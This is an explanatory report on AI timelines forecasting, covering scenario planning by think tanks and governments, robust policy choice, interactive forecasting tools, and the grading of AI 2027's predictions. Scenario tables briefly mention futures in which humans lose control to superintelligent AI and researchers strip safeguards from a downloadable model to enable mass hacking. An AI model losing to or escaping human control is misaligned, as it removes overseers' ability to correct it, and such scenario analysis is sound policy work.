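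Convergence Analysis gives a simple example with two uncertainties. AGI could arrive in about five years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future, and making AI safe could be easy, moderately difficult or very difficult, which gives nine scenarios. Considering the uncertainties together matters because a late arrival might be better if safety is difficult, while an early one might be better if safety is easy.

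The number of combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law, which has 486 possible combinations, and Kilian and colleagues' study of AI risk, which has 15,116,544. Nobody can test a policy against that many futures, so the final set depends largely on which ones researchers discard.

### Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

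The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developed its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present them in *Advanced AI*. According to the Centre's account of its method, the team listed 25 uncertainties and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. For instance, AI research counts as automated if AI can speed up the whole process at least threefold.

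Nine such questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team gives four examples of what it ruled out, including an arms race between America and China without automated AI research. Those four rules alone leave 210 combinations, so to get down to about ten, the team had to make many more judgements about which futures were similar and which mattered to policymakers.

The team considered it plausible that anyone could download powerful AI models and nobody would misuse them on a large scale, but it left out these futures because misuse is more relevant to policy. The proportion of scenarios that go badly therefore doesn't show how likely AI is to go badly.

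The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | What happens | Alternative endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses | Cheap AI spreads peacefully, or hackers misuse it on a huge scale |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate with capable AI agents | Digital workers drive growth, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge |
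| Diplomacy | A serious incident slows AI development | Development continues under licence, or competition undermines a pause |
| Arms Race | America and China build rival state-backed projects | War over Taiwan, or a long standoff |
| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | Humans lose control, or many developers share the lead |

Each pair of endings follows the same story up to a turning point. In the centre's Plateau scenario, the leading company begins a huge training run in early 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave and cheap, modest AI spreads. If it succeeds, the ending is worse, because a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a group of researchers removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

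Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but added the standoff after experts argued that rivals might be more cautious. The centre doesn't claim to have an academic framework or a method others can replicate, and it says the scenarios aren't predictions.

### Official sets

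*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, is a comparable set. For the original version, written in 2023, the office chose five uncertainties and two extremes for each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and again has five scenarios.

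Unlike a timelines forecast, the British scenarios fix the year at 2030 and vary what AI can do by then. In two scenarios, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In two others, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the last, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

The two low-capability scenarios have very different consequences. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, adoption is much wider, many people lose their jobs and security measures are less effective. Even with a perfect forecast of capability, ministers wouldn't know which of these to expect.

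The British scenarios also leave out British government action, so that departments can test their policies against them. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, made a binding international agreement one of its nine uncertainties.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a simpler set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths AI could take, from stalled to accelerated progress. It is a working paper and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

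Sets of contrasting scenarios go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science did not publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025, and it replaced them 14 months later.

### Choosing a policy when the date is uncertain

This example, with invented scores, shows how a policy can be robust even without a robust forecast date. Suppose a government can afford only one of three policies. It scores each from 0 to 100 on how much good it would do if transformative AI arrived in 2028, in 2033 and in 2045.

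| Policy | 2028 | 2033 | 2045 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules for today's AI companies | 80 | 40 | 20 | 75 |
| A permanent institute to test new AI systems | 60 | 70 | 60 | 35 |
| A programme to build a new research field | 5 | 80 | 95 | 75 |

A policy's shortfall is the gap between its score and the best available score for the same date. The institute is not the best choice for any single date, but its largest shortfall is less than half that of either other policy.

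Suppose the government also thinks 2033 is twice as likely as 2045, but has no firm view on how likely 2028 is. The institute has the highest average score for any probability of a 2028 arrival between 25% and 62.5%. Raising that probability from 30% to 60% moves the median arrival date from 2033 to 2028 but doesn't change the decision.

Sarma and colleagues recommend spending on things that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with policies that make sense only for some arrival dates, such as strict near-term safety requirements if it arrives early, or waiting to see how jobs change if it arrives late.

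A policy that takes a long time to set up may be less robust than it looks. If the testing institute needed five years to become useful, its score for 2028 might be 10 instead of 60, and its largest shortfall would rise from 35 to 70. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the recommended preparations wouldn't be ready if human-level AI arrived by 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. They advise governments to begin immediately and prioritize whatever they can do quickly.

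### Planning across a broad range of dates

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. He thinks that when well-informed people continue to disagree, each should take seriously the possibility that the others are right. That leaves a wide distribution of possible dates, and a good plan has to allow for all of it.

He illustrates this by dividing Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

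Ord wants governments to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting later dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the politicians in power and the supply of chips could all be different, so plans that depend on the details of today's world might no longer work.

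If transformative AI arrives late, there is also time for slow projects, such as founding a research field. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. To be equally worthwhile, it would need to be 1.25 times as valuable as a project that has an immediate impact.

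This conclusion depends on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's probabilities, the chance that AI arrives after January 2033 is only 37%, so a project that produces results then would have to be 2.7 times as valuable as an immediate one. Ord also recognises that work on AI safety may be more valuable now, while few people are doing it. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should choose it about half the time.

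### Deciding when to reconsider

Governments can revise a plan as they learn more, so they don't have to settle on one forecast at the start. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimising a policy around a single date. They compare this to military planning for a crisis over Taiwan. Planners prepare for such a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences.

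They also recommend choosing in advance which developments should trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would call into question any plan that assumes AGI is far away.

Both triggers need more exact definitions. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, AI's time horizon will grow from one working week to two in less than four months. But that horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and a government might reasonably want more reliability before it changes course. For the second trigger, Kwa's estimate for the start of 2026 was already between 25% and 50%. Officials would have to decide whose estimate to use, and Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies keep the most informative data to themselves.

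They also caution against tying a trigger to an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. The right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate, so a trigger should start a review.

Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, even before companies release them. Support for workers can start once effects on jobs are visible, but governments need to create the retraining programmes and insurance systems years earlier.

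RAND has tested how officials might behave in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advise the American president. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

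The exercise shows that officials in the same government can have the same intelligence about AI and still disagree about whether there is time to act. Agreeing on a definition beforehand would remove one source of delay. However, the exercise doesn't show that the definitions caused the recommendations, because participants may have favoured definitions that supported what they already wanted to do.

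RAND's exercises also cover crises that could happen well before AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic that followed the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

### How much to spend on each future

A finance ministry could object that it can't decide how to divide a budget from scenarios without probabilities. If it gave each scenario an equal share, the size of that share would depend on the number of scenarios in the set. Using the British set, for example, it would spend a fifth of the money on Take-Off, whether that future had a 2% or a 60% chance of happening.

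The usual defence of leaving out probabilities is that they would distract people from the less likely futures. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that might lead to it. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities doesn't resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

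This defence is strong if one policy does well in every scenario. Convergence Analysis, which also favours scenario planning, thinks most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Choosing a strategy then requires judging which scenarios are more likely. Planners already make such judgements when they discard a combination as implausible, because they are treating its probability as negligible.

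Adding probabilities to an existing set of scenarios is difficult, however, because the probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. The British scenarios can overlap, and the Centre for Future Generations discarded most of its combinations. It would be easier to give probabilities to broader categories, such as the three levels of AI capability in the British set.

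The ministry may not need precise probabilities. In the earlier example, the research programme is the better choice if the chance of a 2028 arrival is below 25%. Officials who put the chance at 30% would therefore choose the same policy as colleagues who put it at 60%, but a different one from someone who put it at 20%. The ministry can work out where its decision changes to see which disagreements between forecasters matter.

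Other hybrids use forecasts to build or choose between scenarios. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each of their uncertainties, then used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking forecasters how the expected date would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. A government could use the answers to judge what its own decisions might achieve, which it couldn't do with a single probability.

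Planners can also watch for signs that one scenario is becoming more likely. For each of its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations projects the size of the largest training run and AI's score on RE-Bench. The largest run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. But the centre warns that slow and fast scenarios can have training runs of similar size, so compute may not distinguish between them. RE-Bench scores should distinguish them more clearly, because they rise by 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in the slow scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. The benchmark will stop being useful once AI approaches the practical maximum score, which the centre expects to be just below 1.7.

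## Interactive tools that let readers change the assumptions

Several timelines models have websites where readers can replace values they disagree with and see whether the predicted date moves by a month or by a decade. This gives readers more freedom than a set of contrasting scenarios, where they can only choose among futures that other people wrote.

### From a slider to a date

Moving a slider on the AI Futures Model's site starts a chain of calculations. In the version that the modellers launched in December 2025, it went roughly as follows:

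1. The site sends the new value to the project's server, together with all the values the reader left alone.
2. The program extends the trend in time horizons to the required horizon and reads off the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs.
3. It fits a curve for the share of coding that AI can automate. The curve has to reach 100% at that level of effective compute and also match the estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
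4. Starting from the present, the program repeats the model's cycle of calculations in small steps of time.
5. It records when effective compute reaches each milestone, and the site redraws its graphs.

The whole calculation takes about a second. One slider can affect the date in more than one way. For example, a longer required horizon raises the target in step 2 and also stretches the curve in step 3, so AI helps researchers less before they reach the target.

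Changing one setting while another stays fixed can have the opposite effect from the one a reader expects. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, readers can change the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. Narrowing this gap makes full automation arrive later. The requirement for full automation has its own setting and stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, so cutting the gap from 10,000-fold to 100-fold raises the requirement for the first 20% from 10³² to 10³⁴ FLOP. AI then starts to speed up research and attract investment later. A reviewer of Davidson's work noticed that this result kept coming up and advised him to warn readers wherever it might occur.

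### One run or thousands

A slider usually produces a single run, with one value for each input, instead of a Monte Carlo simulation. The median date from a simulation often differs from the date produced by a single run with every input at its median.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the time horizon's doubling time is equally likely to be three, four or eight months, and that the milestone is equally likely to be five, six or 12 doublings away. A single run at the middle values gives a wait of 4 × 6, or 24 months. The nine possible combinations give waits of 15, 18, 20, 24, 36, 40, 48, 48 and 96 months, with a median of 36. Each input's high value is much further from the middle value than its low value is, so a high value lengthens the wait far more than a low value shortens it.

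If only the doubling time were uncertain, the waits would be 18, 24 and 48 months, and the median would match the single run. The median can therefore differ from the single run because several inputs vary at once, even when each input always moves the date in the same direction.

A single run of the Full Takeoff Model with Davidson's chosen settings reaches AGI in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. The Monte Carlo analysis on the tool's website instead draws the inputs from distributions that represent Davidson's beliefs, and its median year for AGI is 2043. Changes between versions of the model may explain some of the difference.

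Readers can also misjudge the length of a typical takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. In the same set of simulations, the median date for automating 20% of the economy is early 2038, and the median date for automating all of it is five years later, but the median time between the two is only 2.9 years. The analysis calculates each median separately, so they can come from different runs.

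One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a graph of the overall probability of superintelligence by each date, without working it out from the forecast for the Automated Coder. To produce one, the modeller has to add the takeoff time to the Automated Coder's arrival date within each run, rather than add the two medians, because early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff in the model.

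### What each tool offers

The four main tools differ in which inputs readers can change and how they handle uncertainty.

| Tool | What readers can change | Results | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | The model's parameters, including the compute requirement | Graphs and tables of automation, research and economic growth | Single runs, with separate reports on 10,000 samples |
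| Direct Approach | The imitation test, spending, hardware and algorithmic progress | Probability of transformative AI by each year | A distribution of dates, drawn afresh each time |
| GATE | Economic assumptions, such as whether workers can change jobs | Paths for investment, automation and output | An option to make investors unsure how much compute automation takes |
| AI Futures Model | Five main sliders and a longer list of advanced settings | Path of AI's abilities, with dates for milestones | Single runs, with separate forecasts from many simulations |

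The Full Takeoff Model's site has the widest range of supporting material. Epoch AI added an interactive description of the mathematics and a side-by-side comparison of several scenarios that readers can use as starting points. The AI Futures site shows forecasts based on individual modellers' settings, so readers can see how much two people who built the same model disagree.

Access to the code lets outsiders change assumptions that have no slider. Epoch AI put the Full Takeoff Model's code on GitHub and invited readers to report problems there. It also published a Python notebook for the Direct Approach. Convergence Analysis had to copy that notebook to test new scaling-law constants, because the website didn't let users edit them. Kwa published a notebook with his simplified model for METR but provided no sliders. Notebooks like these are more flexible than a website but useful only to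 people who can program.

### A session with the Direct Approach

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Rose Hadshar describes a session in which she and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced three of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting answers to questions related to catastrophic risks. About two-thirds of the experts who answered the relevant questions specialised in AI or in existential risk generally.

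| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Current cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| **Median date** | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| **Probability by 2050** | 70% | 38% | 49% |
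| **Probability by 2100** | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending had the most influence on the date, closely followed by growth in algorithmic efficiency. The current cost had much less influence. Starting at $35 million instead of $60 million gives about 40% less compute. At the middle of Epoch's ranges, growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency together multiply effective compute by more than four each year, which makes up the difference in under five months.

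The current cost matters more when the growth rates are lower. At the middle of the superforecasters' ranges, spending and algorithms multiply effective compute by only about 1.5 a year, so making up the same difference takes about 15 months. Cheaper hardware would shorten both delays. A reader who first changed the current cost alone, saw little effect and then ignored it would miss how its effect depends on the growth rates.

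The experts' run is easier to interpret because they agreed with Epoch on the current cost, so their lower growth rates alone moved the median by 16 years.

These inputs don't perfectly represent the forecasters' views. The tournament collected 90% intervals, but the tool treats them as 80% intervals, which makes the forecasters look less certain than they were. The question about algorithms concerned image classification, the same kind of evidence that led Cotra to underestimate progress in language models. Later researchers measured threefold yearly gains, well above either group's range.

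The tool gives slightly different answers each time it is run with the same inputs, because it draws a new random sample. Hadshar therefore averaged five results for each set of inputs. In about 50 attempts, three medians came out later than 2100, many decades from the others. After consulting Epoch's team, she concluded that these were very likely a glitch and left them out. Someone who ran the tool only once and got one of these results could have mistaken it for a real forecast.

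The default date has changed too. Hadshar's defaults gave a median of 2036, and Convergence Analysis later got 2033 from the same website. A date from an interactive tool therefore means little unless the reader also records the version and settings.

### What readers found on the AI Futures site

After the AI Futures Model came out, a forum reader set the difficulty growth factor to 1, which removes the acceleration in time horizons. He thought this arguably matched the recent trend. With that setting, the model's forecast for the Automated Coder was 2042, between Kokotajlo's 2034 and Kwa's 2049 for the same change.

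Such dates also depend on the required horizon. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other inputs unchanged, because replacing superexponential growth with a constant doubling time also changes what a given horizon means. If an AI that outperforms people at every length of task has an infinite horizon, 125 years may be a reasonable milestone before that. Someone who rejects that premise may consider a much shorter horizon sufficient.

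A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement held this second view. He expected horizons to keep growing exponentially and thought that a horizon of one month, at 80% reliability, might be enough for a superhuman coder. If horizons double every four months, reaching 125 years takes three and a half years longer than reaching one month. To enter his view, he would have to move the sliders for both the growth factor and the required horizon. If he changed only the growth factor, the tool would give a much later date than he expected.

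Kokotajlo replied that this combination was reasonable and that the modellers had built the tool so that people could express it. This gives the tool an advantage over a published date. The physicist and the modellers disagree about whether an infinite horizon makes sense, but they can use the same model to find out how much the disagreement affects the forecast.

Another commenter questioned the same requirement, pointing out that METR gave AIs only basic tools, whereas a company could build software that splits a large project into parts and checks each one. An AI with a fairly short measured horizon might then manage much longer projects. One of the modellers agreed that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable, but he hadn't considered the effect important enough to estimate. Readers can lower the requirement with a slider, but they still have to guess by how much.

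A setting can also conflict with past evidence that the reader doesn't think to check. Changing the growth factor to 1 in Kwa's model moves the date to 2049, but one participant in a discussion of the model suggested that recent gains in uplift might already count against that date. If AI gave programmers little help before 2025 and a lot soon afterwards, a model that predicts a very slow rise in automation doesn't fit that change well.

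### Too many parameters

Some readers found the AI Futures Model overwhelming. One commenter accepted that the model might need its many parameters but objected to having to trust whoever had estimated them and whoever had chosen the equations. A partner at a European venture fund liked the work but said its acronyms and unfamiliar terms made well-educated friends give up on it immediately.

The modellers answered that only five parameters have main sliders because some parameters matter much more than others, and that checkboxes in the advanced settings switch off some of the model's features. They told the venture investor that they see themselves mainly as a research organisation and weren't aiming for as wide an audience as *AI 2027* had reached.

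This makes the tool easier to use, but it only partly addresses the complaint about trust. Kwa counts 33 parameters, so a reader who adjusts only the five main sliders still accepts the authors' values for the other 28. If the authors have underestimated the uncertainty about an input, that input may end up among the advanced settings, where few readers will look.

A smaller model avoids some of these problems. Kwa's has eight parameters, and a reader can form an opinion about all of them in an afternoon. But readers can't use the model to study a superhuman AI's research taste, because Kwa left it out.

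### What sliders can't fix

Interactive tools usually let readers change a model's parameter values but not its causal structure. One critic of the AI Futures Model argued that research taste comes from running experiments and goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI would then have to keep learning from new experiments to stay good at choosing them, which could limit how fast it improves. A modeller replied that representing this would complicate the model and probably not change the results much. The modeller may be right, but the critic couldn't check by moving a slider, because the model treats taste as a general skill that rises with effective compute.

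Another forum reader thought the debate should focus less on whether AI would reach a one-year time horizon in three years or seven, and more on whether reaching it would mean that transformative AI was close. The sliders help with the first question, but answering the second requires evidence of how performance on METR's tasks relates to actual jobs.

Default values also limit what readers explore. Convergence Analysis found that the Direct Approach tool stalled when users entered values too far from the original ones, so a reader who considers Epoch's estimates badly wrong may be unable to test their own. People who are unsure of a value tend to stay near the number they are shown, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The inputs that users leave unchanged also affect the result. Hadshar's date of 2065, for example, reflects the superforecasters' views on only three inputs and Epoch's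 on nearly everything else.

A user can also keep moving sliders until the date looks right, which is easy because many combinations give the same date. In the earlier extrapolation from a 12-hour horizon, each row below gives a wait of about 29.5 months.

| Doubling time | Required horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 11,000 hours (about five and a half working years) |
| 4 months | 2,000 hours (one working year) |
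| 6 months | 360 hours (about two working months) |

Someone who already believes in that date can choose any row and feel that the model supports it. The match is not evidence for the date, because the person chose the inputs to produce it.

Working backwards from a date can still be useful if the reader is honest about it. When the Full Takeoff Model appeared, one enthusiastic user recommended that readers spend ten minutes trying to make it match their intuitions and notice how hard it was. If a date in the 2060s requires values that the reader finds absurd, the reader has to change their mind about the date, the values or the model. The same user also suggested entering a best guess for each of the five or ten most important inputs. That is a better test if the reader writes down the guesses before seeing any dates.

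The displays can suggest more precision than the inputs justify. The *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a median AGI date of 2043.2, but its 10th percentile is 2029 and its 90th is 2100 or later. The ".2" represents about ten weeks in a range of more than 70 years. This apparent precision can also make small discrepancies look important. A commenter noticed that the AI Futures site showed a required horizon of 130 years, while the documentation gave 125. The difference came from rounding and would move the date by about a week at a constant doubling time of four months.

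### Do the tools change what people believe?

Hadshar's comparison shows how far a model's output can be from the beliefs of the people who supplied its inputs. With the superforecasters' values, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' median answer was 3.75% when the tournament's organisers asked them directly. With the experts' values, the model gives 65%, while the experts' own answer was 16%.

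Part of the gap may come from definitions. The tournament defined transformative AI by its economic effect, as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Epoch's tool estimates when AI could automate science, and the economy might take years to respond. But the forecasters may also have doubted that enough compute leads to transformative AI in the way Epoch assumes. Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a probability *w* that the model is right. Then

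*overall probability = w × 53% + (1 − w) × probability if the model is wrong*

*w* could be at most 3.75 ÷ 53, or about 7%, even if transformative AI had no chance of arriving by 2070 when the model is wrong. For the experts, the limit is about 25%. If the definitions match well enough for this calculation, most of the disagreement with Epoch concerns the model's structure, and adjusting the three inputs would not have revealed it.

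The comparison doesn't show whether using the tool would have changed the forecasters' minds. They gave their inputs in 2022, before Epoch released the tool, and Hadshar's team did the calculation for them. Kokotajlo reports that he moved his own forecast towards later dates because the AI Futures Model's results conflicted with his intuition, which he thought was probably wrong. But he helped build that model and knows its assumptions far better than a visitor to the website.

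Climate researchers have more evidence about their own simulators. In an exercise called World Climate, participants play delegates to United Nations negotiations and enter their pledges into a simulator, C-ROADS, which calculates the resulting warming. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants in eight countries before and after these sessions. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency about it and were more willing to act. Gains in willingness to act were correlated with gains in urgency but not with gains in knowledge, so a simulation can motivate people for reasons other than what they learned about the system.

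It is unclear how much of this applies to AI timelines. World Climate combines the C-ROADS simulator with role-play and discussion, whereas most people probably use a timelines model alone. The physics behind C-ROADS is also much better established than any equation for the automation of AI research. A timelines tool with the same effect could leave its users more alarmed, or more reassured, by a model that deserves less trust.

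Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of the AI tools, though one wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could ask people for a forecast before and after they use a tool, and give half of them a version with different default values. If the two groups' final forecasts differed by about as much as the defaults did, users would mostly be adopting the opinions built into the tool. A third group could read a written explanation of the same model instead, to show whether moving the sliders adds anything.

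## Checking forecasts against events and tracking their revisions

Moving a model's sliders shows how much its date depends on the inputs, but not whether the forecast is any good. Forecasters can start to check that before the milestone arrives by grading dated predictions as they come due, or by running a model on old data to see whether it would have predicted what happened next (backtesting). They can also ask why a forecaster revised a date.

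Grading a forecast against events tests its early steps, and backtesting tests a model's equations over a period whose outcome is known. Neither method can test the final steps before the milestone, because those steps have no precedent. Tracking revisions helps separate changes in the world from changes in the forecaster's assumptions.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many numbers and dates, which makes it unusually easy to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares its predictions for 2025 with events. It estimates a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

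OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October, while the scenario has it reaching $500 billion in June. The actual increase took about six months instead of two, so it happened at about a third of the scenario's pace.

| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
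| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that overall progress has run at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on how they average. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%. They prefer the second method because their main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of compute, not how much compute companies will have.

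The grade also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original timelines model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the AI Futures Project's published curve, which contained an error.

The worst result was for uplift in AI research, which reached only 17% of the predicted level, according to the blog Second Thoughts. The blog argues that the 65% mostly reflects things less directly related to AI's real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Much of the shortfall in uplift arose because the starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The modellers later lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for late 2025 is now roughly the same as their original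 estimate for early 2025.

By July 2026, new data had raised the overall pace to about 75%. The August update gives 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging. Some of this change may come from a change in the grading. The AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which removed the large miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. The net effect of dropping both is unclear.

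To turn a pace into a date, the modellers stretch the scenario's calendar from its starting point:

*new date = April 2025 + (date in the scenario − April 2025) ÷ pace*

These estimates use the start of 2027 as the scenario's date for full coding automation. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, that date becomes mid-2027, and at 60% it becomes early 2028. At 65%, the whole takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The February grading then adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August figure of mid-2027 does not include that adjustment.

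### The same events on a slower calendar

A pace below 1 means events are happening later than the scenario predicted, but its order of events could still be right. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world in August 2026 had only reached the scenario's April 2026. The scenario has China merging its AI projects and concentrating its computing power in mid-2026, which at that pace would not be due until about the end of November. The AI Futures Project counted this prediction as more of a miss, but that it hadn't happened by August was weak evidence against the scenario's order of events.

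The same reasoning can protect a scenario from any evidence, because its author can always explain a missing event as a late one. A better test is whether the scenario's parts are ahead of or behind schedule by similar amounts. In the 2025 grading, revenue was slightly ahead and research uplift was far behind, so shifting all the dates by the same amount would not have fit both. The lag in uplift was the more serious problem, because the scenario's 2027 events depend on AI speeding up research.

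The modellers graded most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. They acknowledged that some others were easy. For example, the description of how companies train a chatbot to follow written rules was already accurate when they published it.

Predictions for late 2026 distinguish the scenario from slower forecasts much better. In the original model's central run, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Naam gives a horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April. Reaching 120 hours from there would take nearly five doublings in about nine months. Doubling every four months would bring the horizon to only about 19 hours.

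Naam also compares the scenario with real work inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon at Google at about nine minutes, even shorter than at OpenAI, and calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. His comparison weakens the case that reaching the predicted horizon would have the consequences described in the story. It doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, because the curve was for METR-style tasks and its forecasters expected real work to be harder.

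### Running a model on the past

A simple extrapolation of time horizons is easy to backtest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025. If horizons doubled every seven months, METR's long-run estimate, the leading AI would have reached 3.3 hours by February 2026. If they doubled every 4.5 months, the rate Lifland and Jurkovic chose for 80% horizons in their model, it would have reached 6.3 hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This estimate is evidence against the seven-month rate but is compatible with the faster one.

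A strict backtest would use only what forecasters knew in February 2025, including METR's older set of tasks. Even then, it would test only the growth rate, not what horizon an AI needs to automate coding or how much automated research speeds up progress.

Feedback from automation is the main effect in Kwa's model, and he thinks a backtest is probably not feasible because there was so little automation before 2025. If AI could do 2.5% of AI research in 2024, as Crox estimated, dividing human labour by 0.975 and applying the middle value of *α* in Kwa's equations raises research output by only about 0.5%. Noise in any measurement of algorithmic progress would hide an effect that small. Even at the start of 2026, when Kwa puts the automated share at 25% to 50%, the increase is only about 6% to 16%.

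Old data could still test Kwa's assumptions about compute and about how quickly software gets harder to improve. But the forecast date depends heavily on the automation velocity, which those data barely constrain. In his note for METR, Kwa suggests estimating it in other ways, such as repeating uplift studies over several years, counting how many kinds of work companies automate each year, or giving older AIs the jobs that people now give to newer ones. The last method would recover some of the missing historical data, because researchers can still run many of the old models.

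Backtesting can also reveal plain mistakes, such as the bug that titotal found by running the *AI 2027* timelines model backwards.

### Why the Automated Coder dates moved

A forecaster can change a date because of new data, new parameter values or new equations. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates for all three reasons. In December 2025 it replaced the *AI 2027* model with a new one that gave dates up to five years later, and most of that change came from the new equations.

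| Update | Median forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | New equations |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | New data and parameter values |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | New methods, with little effect on the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (all the forecasters) | New data, mainly from METR |

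AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, attributes the earlier dates to faster progress in coding than the forecasters had expected. They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's expanded set of tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

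The simple extrapolation formula roughly shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 71 minutes is 12.3 doublings short of three working years. Cutting the doubling time moves the forecast about 18 months earlier, and then lowering the required horizon moves it another six months. His median moved by only about a year and a half in total, partly because he expects superexponential growth, which makes the required horizon matter less.

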